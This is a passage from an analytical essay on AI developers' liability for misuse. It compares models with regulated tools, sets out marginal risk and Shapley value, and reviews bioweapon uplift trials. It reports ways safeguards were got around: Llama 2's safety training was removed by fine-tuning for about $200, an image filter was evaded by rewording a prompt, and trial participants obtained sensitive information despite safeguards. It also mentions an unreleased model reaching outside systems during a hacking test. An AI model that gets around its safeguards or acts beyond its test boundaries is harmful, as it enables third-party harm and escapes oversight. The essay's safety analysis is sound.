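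Makers of operating systems have other duties, however. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act, which became law in 2024, classes operating systems as "important" products. Manufacturers must sell them without known exploitable flaws, set secure defaults, and provide security updates, usually for at least five years. From September 2026, manufacturers must also report flaws that attackers are actively exploiting, with a first warning within 24 hours. Most of the other duties apply from December 2027. Fines can reach €15 million or 2.5 percent of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

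But these duties are meant to protect people from attacks on the products they use. They don't require Microsoft to stop a fraudster from typing letters on a Windows laptop. The premise about operating systems is therefore roughly right if "misuse" means what owners do with their own computers. Operating systems are still regulated, though, and their makers can't ignore the criminals who exploit them. A jailbroken chatbot falls somewhere between an attack on a product and misuse by its owner. The user defeats the product's protections, as a hacker does, but the person who gets hurt is usually a third party rather than the product's owner.

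### Glassware, pill presses and fermenters

The premise is weaker for laboratory equipment, which ranges from test tubes to machines that could help produce a biological weapon. American drug law mentions the three-neck round-bottom flask by name. Chemists and makers of illegal drugs both use it because it lets them stir a mixture, heat it and add ingredients at the same time. It is a crime to distribute one while knowing, intending or "having reasonable cause to believe" that someone will use it to make drugs illegally. The same rule covers tablet presses and any other equipment that people can use to make drugs.

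"Reasonable cause to believe" is a much lower standard than the one the Supreme Court applied to Cox or the gun makers. A supplier can't escape liability by declining to think about a suspicious order. But a supplier who sells a flask to a university has no reason to believe it will be misused, so the law doesn't restrict most sales.

Another part of the same law covers equipment and chemicals on an official surveillance list. A supplier faces civil penalties for selling a listed item to someone who uses it to make illegal drugs, if the supplier recklessly disregarded that possibility. If the government notifies a company in writing that a customer has used such supplies to make drugs, and the company sells that customer more of them two weeks later, a court will presume that the company was reckless unless it can show otherwise. Cox received far more warnings and owed nothing under copyright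 law, but its warnings came from a private firm and identified an internet connection rather than a customer. Congress also seems to have considered illegal drugs more serious than music piracy.

Regulators watch pill presses most closely because criminals use them to make counterfeit medicines, sometimes with fentanyl. Anyone who sells one has to identify the buyer, keep a record and report the sale to the Drug Enforcement Administration, even if nothing about the buyer is suspicious. In 2024 eBay agreed to pay $59 million to settle allegations that it hadn't met these requirements for presses sold through its site. The rules applied to eBay even though it sells many other kinds of goods.

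The main controls on biological equipment apply to exports. The Australia Group, an informal association of more than 40 countries and the EU, keeps a common list of dual-use biological equipment that its members require a license to export. The list covers fermenters that hold at least 20 liters, certain freeze-dryers and centrifugal separators, chambers for testing aerosols, and some machines for making DNA. A brewery or a vaccine factory might have legitimate uses for several of these items. The list doesn't cover the microscopes and test tubes that a school would buy. Exporters that follow the rules don't become responsible for what a licensed buyer later does. Exporting listed equipment without the required license is illegal even if no one builds a weapon.

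Controls on made-to-order DNA are much looser than you might expect given its dangers. A customer sends a sequence to a company, which makes the DNA and posts it back. Many of the largest suppliers have voluntarily screened orders since 2009 through the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, comparing each sequence with the genes of dangerous pathogens and checking who the customer is. In 2024 the White House science office issued a framework under which researchers with federal funding would have to buy from suppliers that screen their orders. A supplier whose customers had no federal funding could have ignored it. In May 2025 President Trump ordered the office to revise or replace the framework within 90 days, and the deadline passed without a new version. The British government's 2024 screening guidance is voluntary.

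So American law imposed a clearer duty to check the buyer of a pill press than the buyer of synthetic DNA. This shows that existing rules are an unreliable measure of how careful a toolmaker should be, because sometimes legislators haven't got around to a problem. A DNA supplier that skips the checks can still be to blame. If it knows that its competitors screen orders, and knows why, it would have a hard time explaining why it sent part of a dangerous virus to a stranger.

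### The copier that refuses

A few ordinary tools are built to block some criminal uses. Many color copiers won't reproduce banknotes, which they detect partly by a pattern of small circles in the design. In early 2004, users of Adobe's image editor, Photoshop, discovered that the new version wouldn't open pictures of certain banknotes. Adobe had added software that a group of central banks developed to deter counterfeiting. The central banks say companies adopt it voluntarily.

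The banknote software supports Wentworth's view that Adobe could make Photoshop recognize driver's licenses without ruining the program. People kept using Photoshop after it began blocking images of banknotes. They can still edit holiday photographs and, with enough time, even draw a banknote from scratch. A general-purpose product can evidently block one narrow use without losing its others. Ng's motor can't do this because it can't detect whether it is in a blender or a bomb.

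The refusal also blocks some people with lawful reasons to reproduce banknotes, such as illustrating a book about money, and a determined counterfeiter can switch to other software. Central banks accept these drawbacks because stopping casual counterfeiters is still worthwhile. Narayanan and Kapoor defend refusals by AI models on similar grounds.

Still, banknotes are an unusually easy case because they come in a limited number of designs, central banks can add marks that help machines recognize them, and hardly anyone needs a perfect copy. A request for help with a phishing email has no such marks. The banknote example therefore supports refusals where developers can recognize the harmful request and refusing would inconvenience few honest users. It doesn't show how to handle the many requests that are harmless from one person and dangerous from another.

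### What makes the duties grow

Three things tend to make a toolmaker's duties stricter:

- **Specialization.** The more specialized an item is for harm, the less its maker can rely on its other uses. A video recorder was safe because it had substantial lawful uses, and the Budapest Convention singles out programs designed mainly for crime.
- **Severity.** Exporters need licenses for fermenters that could produce a biological weapon, but not for ordinary kitchen mixers.
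- **Knowledge.** A flask seller who has reason to suspect a particular customer can commit a crime by making a sale that would otherwise be routine.

These tendencies have exceptions, and guns are an obvious one. Guns are more specialized for harm than almost anything else on sale, and the harm is severe, yet American law protects their makers from lawsuits more than it protects most other manufacturers. DNA screening is another exception. Politics, history and the strength of an industry's lobby also affect which toolmakers have to take precautions, so the pattern is better evidence of what people consider reasonable after thinking about a particular danger than of any general legal principle.

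The pattern supports the view that users are to blame. Five times in a row, the Supreme Court refused to hold a company responsible for somebody else's wrong just because it knew in general that misuse occurred. Most of the stricter duties are narrow, and nobody requires the maker of an operating system to investigate its customers. A law that made AI developers pay for every email scam would treat them much more harshly than the makers of comparable tools.

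But the premise that toolmakers bear no responsibility for misuse is not true of all tools. Makers of operating systems and typewriters bear almost none, while makers of pill presses clearly bear some. This fits best with Grimmelmann and Widder's case-by-case approach. The law on flasks is a good example, since selling the same flask can be legal one day and a crime the next, depending on what the seller has learned in between.

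People who favor controls on frontier AI can point out that exporters of fermenters need licenses without having done anything wrong. But an equivalent of the 20-liter threshold is harder to find for AI, because a model's dangerous abilities are more difficult to measure than a fermenter's volume and may be a tiny part of what it can do. Most of these rules also put whole products into categories, with fermenters in one and word processors in another. A single model can belong in both, depending on the request, so we learn little from comparing developers with toolmakers in general until we know what kind of help the model gave.

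## How specific a model's help is, and how much it adds

Attackers need an operating system, and so do nearly all the computers they target. If contributing to a harm means only that the harm wouldn't have happened otherwise, operating systems contribute to nearly every cyberattack. AI models contribute to only some, because an attacker who loses access to a chatbot can carry on with search engines and older hacking tools.

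Yet hardly anybody thinks that Microsoft is more to blame for cybercrime than the maker of a model that writes malicious code. One reason is that an operating system gives attackers the same help as everyone else. It opens files, runs programs and connects to networks, which is as useful for paying a bill as for stealing from a bank. Its help has low *specificity*, which is the degree to which a tool's help bears on the harmful task in particular rather than on everything its user does. The other reason is that Microsoft can't withhold this help from attackers alone. The only sure way to keep Windows from them would be to stop selling it, which would also deprive the hospitals and banks they attack.

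Specificity matters to blame mainly because a maker can often refuse specific help without refusing everything else. Sometimes a seller can also refuse selectively when the product isn't specific to harm. A knife isn't specific to murder, but a shopkeeper can refuse to sell one to a customer who admits to planning a stabbing.

*Protecting Society from AI Misuse* (Anderljung and Hazell, 2023) describes a case that shows the difference. In 2021 two researchers experimented with MegaSyn, a program that designs molecules for new drugs. It normally rewards molecules likely to have a useful effect on the body and penalizes toxic ones. The researchers reversed this by swapping a 1 and a 0, then ran the program for a few hours on a 2015 MacBook. The program listed more than 40,000 toxic molecules and predicted that some would be deadlier than the nerve agent VX.

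The researchers needed a computer as much as they needed MegaSyn, but Apple could hardly have built a laptop that could be used to design medicines but not poisons. A company that offered a program like MegaSyn on its own computers could do much more to prevent misuse. Anderljung and Hazell suggest that it filter out molecules above a certain toxicity and let scientists working on antidotes apply for an exception. But the researchers had built MegaSyn from public data and software, so a filter wouldn't stop anyone who could build a similar program. Someone would also still have to make the molecules before they could be used as a weapon. MegaSyn's help was highly specific, but it isn't obvious how much it would have added to what a terrorist could already do.

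### Equipment, advice and agents

Equipment gives a wrongdoer the means to do harm. The rented Cybertruck that exploded in Las Vegas could carry explosives because it could carry cargo. Some equipment, such as a pill press, has a more specific use, but its maker usually learns little about what a buyer intends to do with it.

Advice helps only people who don't already know it and are able to use it. Someone who owns a fermenter but keeps killing the bacteria in it may need only a sentence or two. The same advice wouldn't help an expert, who already knows it, or someone who has no fermenter. So advice can be very specific to a crime and still add almost nothing, whereas an operating system can be essential to a crime without being specific to it. Narayanan and Kapoor can therefore accept that a model answers a terrorist's questions about biology and still doubt that it brings an attack much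 closer.

An agent is a model that carries out a task by itself, for example by running programs and reacting to the results. *Path to Astra*, which OpenAI published in September 2026, announced that the company's Astra model had reached the "Critical" level of hacking ability under OpenAI's safety rules. With the right tools and access, Astra can discover unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them, without a person directing each step. Someone who got such a model to attack a hospital might lack the knowledge, skill and time to do it personally, so they would be more like a person who hires a burglar than one who reads a locksmith's manual.

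The comparison with operating systems is therefore weakest for agents. Windows will run a malicious program, but somebody else has to choose the target, find the flaw and write the program. An agent isn't exactly like a hired burglar either, since a burglar knows that burglary is wrong and can be deterred by the threat of prison. If anything, the lack of that deterrent makes the developer's precautions more important.

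### Marginal risk

A model's *marginal risk* is the harm we should expect with the model minus the harm we should expect without it. In the simplest case,

marginal risk = N × (p₁ − p₀) × H

where N is the number of attempts, p₁ is the chance that an attempt succeeds when the model is available, p₀ is the chance when it isn't, and H is the harm done by each success.

Suppose criminals try 1,000 times a year to lock up hospitals' files and demand a ransom, and each success does $5 million of damage. (All the numbers here are invented.) If the model raises the success rate from 2 percent to 3 percent, the expected annual damage rises from $100 million to $150 million, so the marginal risk is $50 million a year. Even if the criminals used the model in all 30 successful attacks, 20 would have succeeded without it.

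The formula assumes that the model changes neither the number of attempts nor the harm each success causes. But a convenient tool can attract people who wouldn't otherwise have tried. If the model attracted another 500 attempts, the total damage would be 1,500 × 0.03 × $5 million, or $225 million, and the marginal risk would be $125 million instead of $50 million. The more general formula is N₁p₁H₁ − N₀p₀H₀, where the subscript 1 means with the model and 0 means without it. An experiment that gives the same task to people with and without a model can help estimate p₁ and p₀, but it reveals little about how many more people would try.

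Marginal risk can also be negative. If the hospitals' security teams use the same model to fix flaws before criminals find them, p₁ may be lower than p₀.

In the original example, however, the formula gives operating systems a marginal risk of the full $150 million, three times the model's, because none of the attacks would succeed without an operating system. Operating systems differ from the model in how much we would lose by getting rid of them. To decide what a maker ought to do, we have to compare the harm a particular precaution would prevent with the benefit it would eliminate.

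### What a refusal saves and costs

Anderljung and Hazell call this comparison the *Misuse-Use Tradeoff*, because almost any attempt to stop bad uses of AI also hinders good ones. They split it into two ratios. The *Value Ratio* compares all the harm from misuse with all the value of legitimate use:

(number of misuses ÷ number of uses) × (average harm of a misuse ÷ average value of a use)

The *Targetedness Ratio* compares how much a precaution affects misuse with how much it affects legitimate use:

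(share of misuses it catches ÷ share of uses it catches by mistake) × (average effect on those misuses ÷ average effect on those uses)

Multiplying the two ratios gives the harm averted divided by the benefit lost. If the result is above 1, the precaution is worth having, unless it is very expensive to build or run.

The table applies this to three filters, again with invented numbers. It assumes that blocking a request removes all of its harm or value. The $1 million is an average over people who misuse virology advice, most of whom would achieve nothing.

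| | Filter on phishing emails | Filter on questions about dangerous viruses | The same virus filter, with exceptions for verified scientists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legitimate requests for each misuse | 10,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Average harm of a misuse | $500 | $1 million | $1 million |
| Average value of a legitimate request | $1 | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| **Value Ratio** | 0.05 | 1 | 1 |
| Share of misuses blocked | 50% | 80% | 80% |
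| Share of legitimate requests blocked | 10% | 40% | 4% |
| **Targetedness Ratio** | 5 | 2 | 20 |
| **Harm averted ÷ benefit lost** | 0.25 | 2 | 20 |

The phishing filter is better targeted than the first virus filter, but it destroys $4 of value for every $1 of harm it prevents. The crude virus filter is worth having because the harm is so much worse. This result depends heavily on the average harm, which nobody knows. If it were $100,000 instead of $1 million, the crude filter's score would fall to 0.2 and it would no longer be worthwhile, but the version with exceptions for scientists would still score 2. Better targeting therefore makes a precaution easier to justify when people disagree about the size of the danger.

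Accurate filters are hard to build. Anderljung and Hazell mention an OpenAI tool for detecting AI-written text, which caught 26 percent of that text and wrongly flagged 9 percent of human-written text. DALL-E 2, OpenAI's image generator at the time, blocked a request for Joe Biden announcing his campaign in a funny hat, but a user who wanted a violent image could ask for a horse lying on its side in a puddle of red liquid.

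Partly for this reason, Anderljung and Hazell, like Narayanan and Kapoor, think society should often prefer to limit the damage from misuse or punish it afterward. But Anderljung and Hazell argue for restricting what models can do, or who can use them, when later defenses are too weak, the potential harm is large and a well-targeted restriction is available. Governments try to stop the spread of nuclear weapons, for example, because it is so hard to defend a city against one. Some products do more harm than good even with no filter, such as DeepNude, an app that used AI to remove women's clothes from photographs. Banning it outright would pass the test because its Value Ratio is above 1.

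The restriction can be on something other than the model. *Protecting society from AI misuse* (Anderljung, Hazell and von Knebel, 2025), a later version of the same paper, gives the example of screening orders for synthetic DNA.

A refusal has less effect if people can get the same help elsewhere. A fraudster whom a chatbot turns away may write the phishing email by hand. When the information is public, a refusal also does little harm to honest users, who can find it elsewhere too, though people often conclude only that the refusal is pointless. The effects on attackers and honest users may still differ in size. A determined attacker may search for longer than a curious student, which counts against refusing. But a would-be terrorist with no training may have only the chatbot, while a professional virologist has textbooks and colleagues, so a refusal could hinder the terrorist much more than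 the virologist.

### Six steps for judging what a model adds

Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, set out how to collect the evidence for a claim about marginal risk. Their 25 authors include Narayanan. They wrote about open-weight models, but the same steps work for hosted ones:

1. Identify the threat, including who would carry it out, how, and with what resources.
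2. Establish how much of this misuse happens already, without the model.
3. Describe the existing defenses, such as spam filters and criminal law.
4. Look for evidence that the model adds risk beyond this.
5. Consider how easily people could defend against the added risk, perhaps with the help of AI.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

The first three steps give most of the formula's inputs for the world without the model, and the fourth gives p₁. The fifth step matters because p₁ may fall again as defenders adjust.

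Kapoor and colleagues work through two cases, with opposite results. One is fake sexual images of real people. People had long made these with Photoshop, and by 2020 a bot on the messaging app Telegram had produced over 100,000 sexualized images of women. Social media companies could take images down, and a nonprofit called Stop NCII coordinated some of this work. Open-weight image models added a new risk, because once somebody has fine-tuned one to depict a particular person, people with no expertise can easily make images of that person. Several real incidents had already done clear harm. Many image models run on a laptop or phone, so it is too late to stop them from spreading. Kapoor and colleagues would in effect tolerate the general-purpose models, but they think it is both possible and justified to crack down on versions tailored for this kind of abuse.

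Their other case is finding flaws in software. Attackers had used automated tools for years, including "fuzzers", which feed a program large numbers of odd inputs to see what breaks. Defenders had the same tools, and companies paid outsiders to report flaws. Kapoor and colleagues knew of no evidence that criminals had automated the work with open-weight models, and they judged the marginal risk low.

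That judgment, made in February 2024, rested on the openly stated assumptions that defenders would keep their better access to the best tools, that they would invest in using them, and that improvements in the models wouldn't dramatically change the balance between attack and defense. The last assumption looks much less safe now that a model like Astra can find and exploit flaws largely by itself. Astra is a hosted model, so it doesn't refute a judgment about the open-weight models of 2024, but it does make that judgment unsuitable as evidence about today's models.

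Kapoor and colleagues also checked seven earlier studies of misuse against the six steps and found six of them incomplete. They added that an incomplete study may still be right, though it doesn't show on its own that open-weight models increase the risk. They wanted governments to consider further measures once research had shown that the marginal risk was significant. Advocates of stricter controls would reply that this evidence could come too late, because a release can't be undone. Which side should have to prove its case depends on how bad the possible harm is and how much would be lost by waiting, and the six steps don't settle that. Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that their framework doesn't weigh a model's benefits against its risks and can't account for dangers that no one has thought of.

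### Compared with what?

A model's marginal risk also depends on the *baseline*, meaning the situation without it. Kapoor and colleagues allow for several baselines. One could compare an open-weight model with web search, for example, or with a hosted version of the same model, whose safeguards might be poor.

The choice of baseline can greatly change the answer. In the hospital example, suppose attackers succeed 2 percent of the time with web search, 2.8 percent with existing models and 3 percent with a new model. The new model adds $50 million of damage a year compared with web search, and $10 million compared with existing models. Both figures are correct, but small increases can add up. If five models in a row each raise the success rate by 0.2 percentage points, every developer can truthfully say its release made little difference to the existing risk, although the five models together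 have raised the rate from 2 to 3 percent.

Responsibility is harder to assign when several models are equally useful to attackers. Suppose five developers release such models, and any one model would be enough to raise the success rate from 2 to 3 percent. If one developer withdrew its model, attackers would switch to another, so each model adds nothing given the other four. But all five together add $50 million a year. "It would have happened anyway" can't always be a complete excuse, because then none of the developers would be responsible for any of that increase. If five people each slip a lethal dose of poison into the same glass, each can say the victim would have died regardless, but no court would acquit all five.

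The same reasoning applies to operating systems. If Windows disappeared, most attackers would switch to Linux or a Mac, so the marginal risk of any single operating system is close to zero. The puzzle at the start of this section came from imagining all operating systems gone at once, which isn't a fair comparison with removing only one AI model.

One way to divide the harm among the five developers is the *Shapley value*. Suppose the developers release their models one at a time, in random order, and each is charged for the harm its model adds to that of the models already out. The Shapley value is each developer's average charge over all possible orders. The first to release is charged the whole $50 million and the others nothing. Each developer is equally likely to be first, so each one's share is a fifth of the total, or $10 million.

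One advantage of this method is that the shares add up to the harm the models caused. Another is that developers get credit for safeguards that work. If four of the five models reliably refused to help attackers, the fifth would add the full $50 million wherever it came in the order, so its developer's share would be the whole amount.

But the Shapley value measures causal contribution, not culpability. Suppose we include the attackers and the maker of the operating system in the calculation, treating the attackers as one participant and assuming that only one operating system exists. The added harm now requires the attackers, the operating system and at least one of the five models. The attackers and the operating system's maker each get a share of 10/21, or about 48 percent, while each AI developer gets 1/105, or just under 1 percent. The calculation ignores what participants knew or wanted,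 so everyone who was indispensable gets the same share. It may therefore be a fair way to split a bill among similar developers once we have decided that they ought to pay, but we can't use it to make that decision.

A developer deciding whether to release a model will prevent very little harm by withholding it if four equivalent models are permanently available. Withholding it will also deprive honest users of very little, though they may benefit from more competition. But rivals seldom release equivalent models on the same day. A developer that releases six months before anyone else adds six months of damage, or $25 million in the example, and uses up some of the preparation time that Toner calls an adaptation buffer. Saying that others will release one soon is therefore a weaker excuse than saying that they already have. It also relies on a prediction, and rivals may be waiting to see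 what this developer does.

### When a rival releases first

AI companies have had to decide whether to count their competitors in the baseline. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, its rules for models that could cause severe harm, has a section on marginal risk. When OpenAI revised these rules in April 2025, it announced that it might adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system "without comparable safeguards". It said it would first rigorously confirm that the risks had changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment, assess that the change didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards "at a level more protective". Fortune (2025) reported that the clause drew criticism.

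There is a sensible argument against requiring OpenAI to keep its refusals if attackers can already get the same help from a rival's unprotected model. The refusals may no longer stop many attackers, but they still get in the way of honest users.

The rule causes trouble if every company adopts it. Suppose five companies each block 90 percent of dangerous requests, and one of them lets its rate fall to 50 percent to attract customers. The other four could all drop to 60 percent and still be more protective than their rival. None of them would have increased the overall risk by much, because attackers could already use the weakest model. But the least careful company would have set the standard for everyone. If it later repaired its safeguards, attackers would move to the other four, which would now be the weakest. A company that relaxes its safeguards should therefore be ready to tighten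 them again.

How the rival released its model also matters, because publishing the weights changes the baseline permanently, while a hosted model may change it only temporarily. If OpenAI takes this difference seriously, the first condition, that it confirm a real change in the risks, is harder to meet.

OpenAI's rules may change again. In May 2026 the company published a separate document to show how its practices fit new laws, but wrote that the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" of its approach (OpenAI, 2026). According to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026), OpenAI was preparing another version of the framework in August, after an unreleased model had reached outside systems during a test of its hacking ability.

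### Information that is already public

Legislators in three states have chosen a different baseline. California's SB 53 took effect on January 1, 2026, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025). It requires large developers of frontier models to publish how they assess and reduce "catastrophic risk", according to the text in AGORA's database of AI laws (*California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). Its definition of that risk leaves out risk from information that people can already get "in a substantially similar form" from a public source other than a foundation model.

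Books, websites and scientific papers are therefore part of the baseline, but rival models aren't. This avoids the problem of the five developers, at least for information, because none of them can use the exclusion by pointing out that the other four models give the same answer. The definition also requires that a model "materially contribute" to a disaster, and a developer might still argue that its model wouldn't if four others would have served equally well. The law doesn't stop a company from relaxing its safeguards after a rival's release, but a large developer that makes a material change to its published safety framework has to publish the change and a justification within 30 days.

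The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* contain the same exclusion. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* (2026) reports that the governor of Illinois signed that state's law on July 6, 2026. Both laws take effect on January 1, 2027, although some of the main duties in Illinois start a year later, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). New York's law also lets a large developer argue that another person or factor may be responsible for a harm, which preserves a version of the argument that blame belongs to the user.

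OpenAI made a similar appeal to public information after the explosion in Las Vegas, but much depends on what counts as a "substantially similar form", which none of the three laws defines. If a model repeats a recipe from a website, the exclusion clearly applies. It is less clear whether it applies when a model collects facts from forty papers, puts them in order and adapts them to the equipment in someone's garage, since finding and combining those public facts may have been the hard part. And if someone asks why their own experiment failed, the answer may not exist anywhere else.

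The exclusion is also only a rough substitute for measuring marginal risk. It treats public information as adding nothing, but convenience alone may raise the chance of success or tempt more people to try. Some people who would spend a few minutes questioning a chatbot, as the Las Vegas reporter did, wouldn't spend a weekend in a library. Still, officials can check whether a recipe is online much more easily than they can estimate p₁ − p₀, which is a good reason to put the simpler test in a law. That reason does less to excuse a developer that knows its model makes scattered information much easier to use.

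The exclusion also doesn't cover what agents do, because it applies only to information. Lists of known security flaws are public, so a model that recites one adds little. But if a model uses such a list to break into a power company without meaningful human supervision, its developer can't rely on the exclusion, because the harm comes from the model's actions.

The baseline may also change over time. If a user posts a model's answer on a website, which isn't itself a foundation model, it is unclear under the definitions whether the website counts as a public source. If it does, one developer's careless release could add dangerous information to the baseline for all the others.

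## What experiments and attacks show about uplift

To estimate a model's marginal risk, we have to know how much better people do with it than without it. Researchers call this increase in ability *uplift*. They usually measure it by giving some people a model, giving similar people only the internet, and setting both groups the same task. If they assign people to the groups at random, the experiment is a *randomized controlled trial*.

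Most of these experiments concern biological weapons. Researchers can't ask volunteers to make one, so they use substitutes, such as written plans and harmless laboratory work. The results depend heavily on the substitute and on how old the models were.

### An experiment with no internet-only group

Gopal, Helm-Burger and colleagues (2023), in *Will releasing the weights of future large language models grant widespread access*, asked 17 people, ranging from beginners to graduate students in synthetic biology, to pose as bioterrorists who wanted the influenza virus behind the 1918 pandemic. That virus would probably not spread far today, because people have some immunity to its descendants. For one to three hours, the participants put openly malicious questions to two versions of Llama 2, an open-weight model from Meta. The original nearly always refused. The other version, which programmers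 had fine-tuned to ignore its safety training, nearly always tried to help. Nobody got all the information they would have needed, though one person came very close.

Gopal and colleagues provided good evidence about safeguards. They estimated that training Llama 2 cost about $5 million, while removing its safeguards cost about $200. They concluded that publishing the weights of more capable models would give more people the means to obtain pandemic viruses, however good the original safeguards were. They suggested making developers liable for any misuse of published weights that caused more than a set amount of damage.

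But no group used only the internet, so the experiment couldn't show that the model helped more than a search engine would have. The researchers themselves had worked out several routes to the virus from published sources.

An online critic checked the biological evidence behind a policy paper on open models and found that the experiment it relied on also had no internet-only group. The critic argued that a model adds to the danger only if people can't easily get its information elsewhere and the lack of that information is a real obstacle. For a nuclear bomb, for example, the real obstacle is getting the uranium. The critic added that if good web search hadn't been invented until 2020, researchers could have run the same experiment on a search engine and called for restrictions on it.

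One of the paper's authors, speaking personally, conceded that an internet-only control group would have made the study much more rigorous, and that without one, the study didn't show that existing open models significantly increased the risk from non-experts. But the author stood by the claim about future models, arguing that a model is useful less as a store of facts than as a cheap tutor that can explain the finer points of an experiment. The author asked whether skeptics would also bet that language models would have no effect on drug research over the next three to ten years.

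The critic replied that a tutor in ordinary biology would be nearly as useful to a terrorist as a tutor in weapons. Most of a student's questions sound innocent, so hosted models would answer them too. If that is right, the help has low specificity, like an operating system's, and refusals would prevent little of it. Someone else in the discussion pointed out that paper and electric lighting are also useful in a weapons laboratory, and wanted evidence that AI helps more with biological weapons than with work in general. Another replied that the important question is whether AI helps attackers more than defenders. The trials that followed tested the simpler question of whether a model helps more than the internet alone.

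### RAND and OpenAI add the missing group

*The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024), a report from the research organization RAND, describes a trial with 12 teams of three researchers. Each team planned a biological attack in one of four scenarios. For each scenario, one team had only the internet and two teams also had a chatbot from the summer of 2023. Each person could work up to 80 hours over seven weeks.

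Eight experts scored each plan from 1 to 9 for its biology and again for its practicality as an operation. Mouton and colleagues multiplied the two scores and took the square root, because an attack needs both sound biology and a workable operation. A plan that scored 9 for biology and 1 for operations would get 3, rather than the 5 an ordinary average would give. The researchers found no statistically significant difference between plans made with and without a chatbot. The chatbots gave some troubling answers, but these mostly repeated what was already online.

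Only four teams worked without a chatbot, so the trial could have missed a moderate effect. Walsh (2024), in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, also pointed out that the trial tested planning and not the ability to carry out a plan. Some teams had struggled to get past the chatbots' safeguards, so RAND added a team with long experience of language models. That team scored almost twice as high as the comparable teams, but its members were also good at interpreting academic papers. RAND concluded that who was on a team mattered more than whether the team had a chatbot.

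OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) describes a larger trial, with 50 biologists who had PhDs and laboratory experience, and 50 students. Half of each group had only the internet, and the other half also had GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model. The biologists with GPT-4 used a version that didn't refuse dangerous questions. Everyone answered written questions about five stages of creating a biological threat. Graders marked the answers out of 10 without knowing which came from people with GPT-4.

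GPT-4 raised average accuracy by 0.88 points for the biologists and 0.25 for the students, and it saved neither group any time. OpenAI reported that none of the differences was statistically significant, meaning that chance alone could easily have produced them. Researchers who make many comparisons at once often require stronger evidence for each one, because more comparisons make it more likely that an impressive result will appear by chance. According to Walsh, critics objected to OpenAI's use of such a correction because the results would have been significant without it.

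A developer deciding whether to add safeguards shouldn't rely on statistical significance alone, as OpenAI acknowledged. Small trials can miss important effects, while very large ones can detect trivial effects. Still, if GPT-4 had turned students into competent weapon makers, the difference would probably have been more than a quarter of a point.

Together, the two trials are fairly good evidence that the chatbots of 2023 gave would-be attackers little more than search engines did. OpenAI noted that participants found published protocols more easily than it expected, even for quite dangerous pathogens. That weakens the case for blaming GPT-4, but it is also a reason to worry about what is already online.

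### Good answers and failed experiments

Written tests soon began to give different results. In trials Anthropic ran in 2025, its models gave novices notable help with planning how to acquire biological weapons, which contributed to the stricter safeguards on Claude Opus 4. The trials were small, and each tested a single model.

Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, gave 57 novices difficult biology problems, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Some novices had only the internet, and others could also use several leading models of mid-2025. The novices with models were about four times as accurate. They also beat experts on three of the four question sets with expert scores, though the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question. The models alone often did better than novices using them. Almost 90 percent of participants said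 they had little difficulty getting sensitive information, despite the models' safeguards.

These results would badly damage the comparison with search engines if correct answers were all that an attacker needed. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested whether the answers helped people do the laboratory work. They recruited 153 people around Boston with almost no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. They randomly assigned 77 to use models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI as well as the internet, and the other 76 to use only the internet. For eight weeks, the participants worked alone in a real laboratory, practicing harmless versions of the steps for making a virus from its genetic sequence. They received safety training but no instruction in the techniques.

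The main test was whether someone could complete all three core tasks, which were growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus. Four people with models (5.2 percent) and five without them (6.6 percent) did so. The difference wasn't statistically significant.

The models seemed to help with parts of the work. In the group with models, 69 percent of participants grew cells successfully, compared with 55 percent in the other group, and on average they did so about six days sooner. They were also ahead at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. When Hong and colleagues pooled the results across tasks, their best estimate was that models made success at a typical task 1.4 times as likely. But the plausible range ran from 0.74 times, which would mean that models made success less likely, to 2.6 times.

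One study found a fourfold improvement and the other found almost none, even though they used models of roughly the same generation. A likely explanation is that answering a question about an experiment is a different skill from doing the experiment. Cells die if someone handles them carelessly, however good the instructions. Both groups in the laboratory named YouTube as their most helpful resource, presumably because a technique is easier to copy after watching it.

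Novices are also bad at supervising a model. Experts usually write the questions used to test models, and they include the right technical terms and relevant details, whereas a beginner may not know what to ask. The models often suggested the wrong DNA sequences and materials, and participants without training had little chance of noticing. Participants who used the models came to think less of them during the trial, while those without access became more convinced that a model would have helped them.

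The laboratory results support part of the case for blaming the user. Narayanan and Kapoor had argued that the hard part of making a biological weapon was the physical work rather than the information, and the results are consistent with that. Ordinary equipment is similar, since owning a good microscope doesn't give someone the skills of a microbiologist.

### Why the laboratory result doesn't settle the matter

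The tasks were much harder than the researchers had expected. They had planned for about 19 percent of the internet group and 40 percent of the model group to complete the core tasks, but only nine of the 153 participants did. With so few successes, the trial couldn't reliably detect even a large effect. If the models had doubled the odds of success, a trial like this would have found a significant difference only 36 percent of the time. Two more successes in the model group would have put it ahead of the internet group.

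The setting may also have understated or overstated what a real attacker could do. Participants couldn't study the tasks after hours, and 40 percent of those with access to models never showed a model a photograph of their work. A determined attacker might be more diligent and take longer than eight weeks. But the researchers supplied the laboratory and materials and let people do the tasks separately. A terrorist would have to get hold of everything and make all the steps work together.

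Most importantly, the trial tested models from mid-2025. Companies have since released much more capable ones, and a finding that one model adds little may not hold for later models. Nobody can run an eight-week laboratory trial for every new model, because the next one may be out before the results are. Developers therefore rely mostly on written tests, even though these may predict laboratory success poorly.

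Anthropic's trials show how performance on written tasks has changed. In April 2026 the company published a system card, or safety report, for Claude Mythos Preview, its most capable model at the time. In one trial, biologists with PhDs but no weapons expertise used versions of the model without its usual safeguards. They had 16 hours to write a complete protocol for recovering a difficult but already published virus. Graders checked the protocols for 18 critical failures, any one of which would have ruined the procedure.

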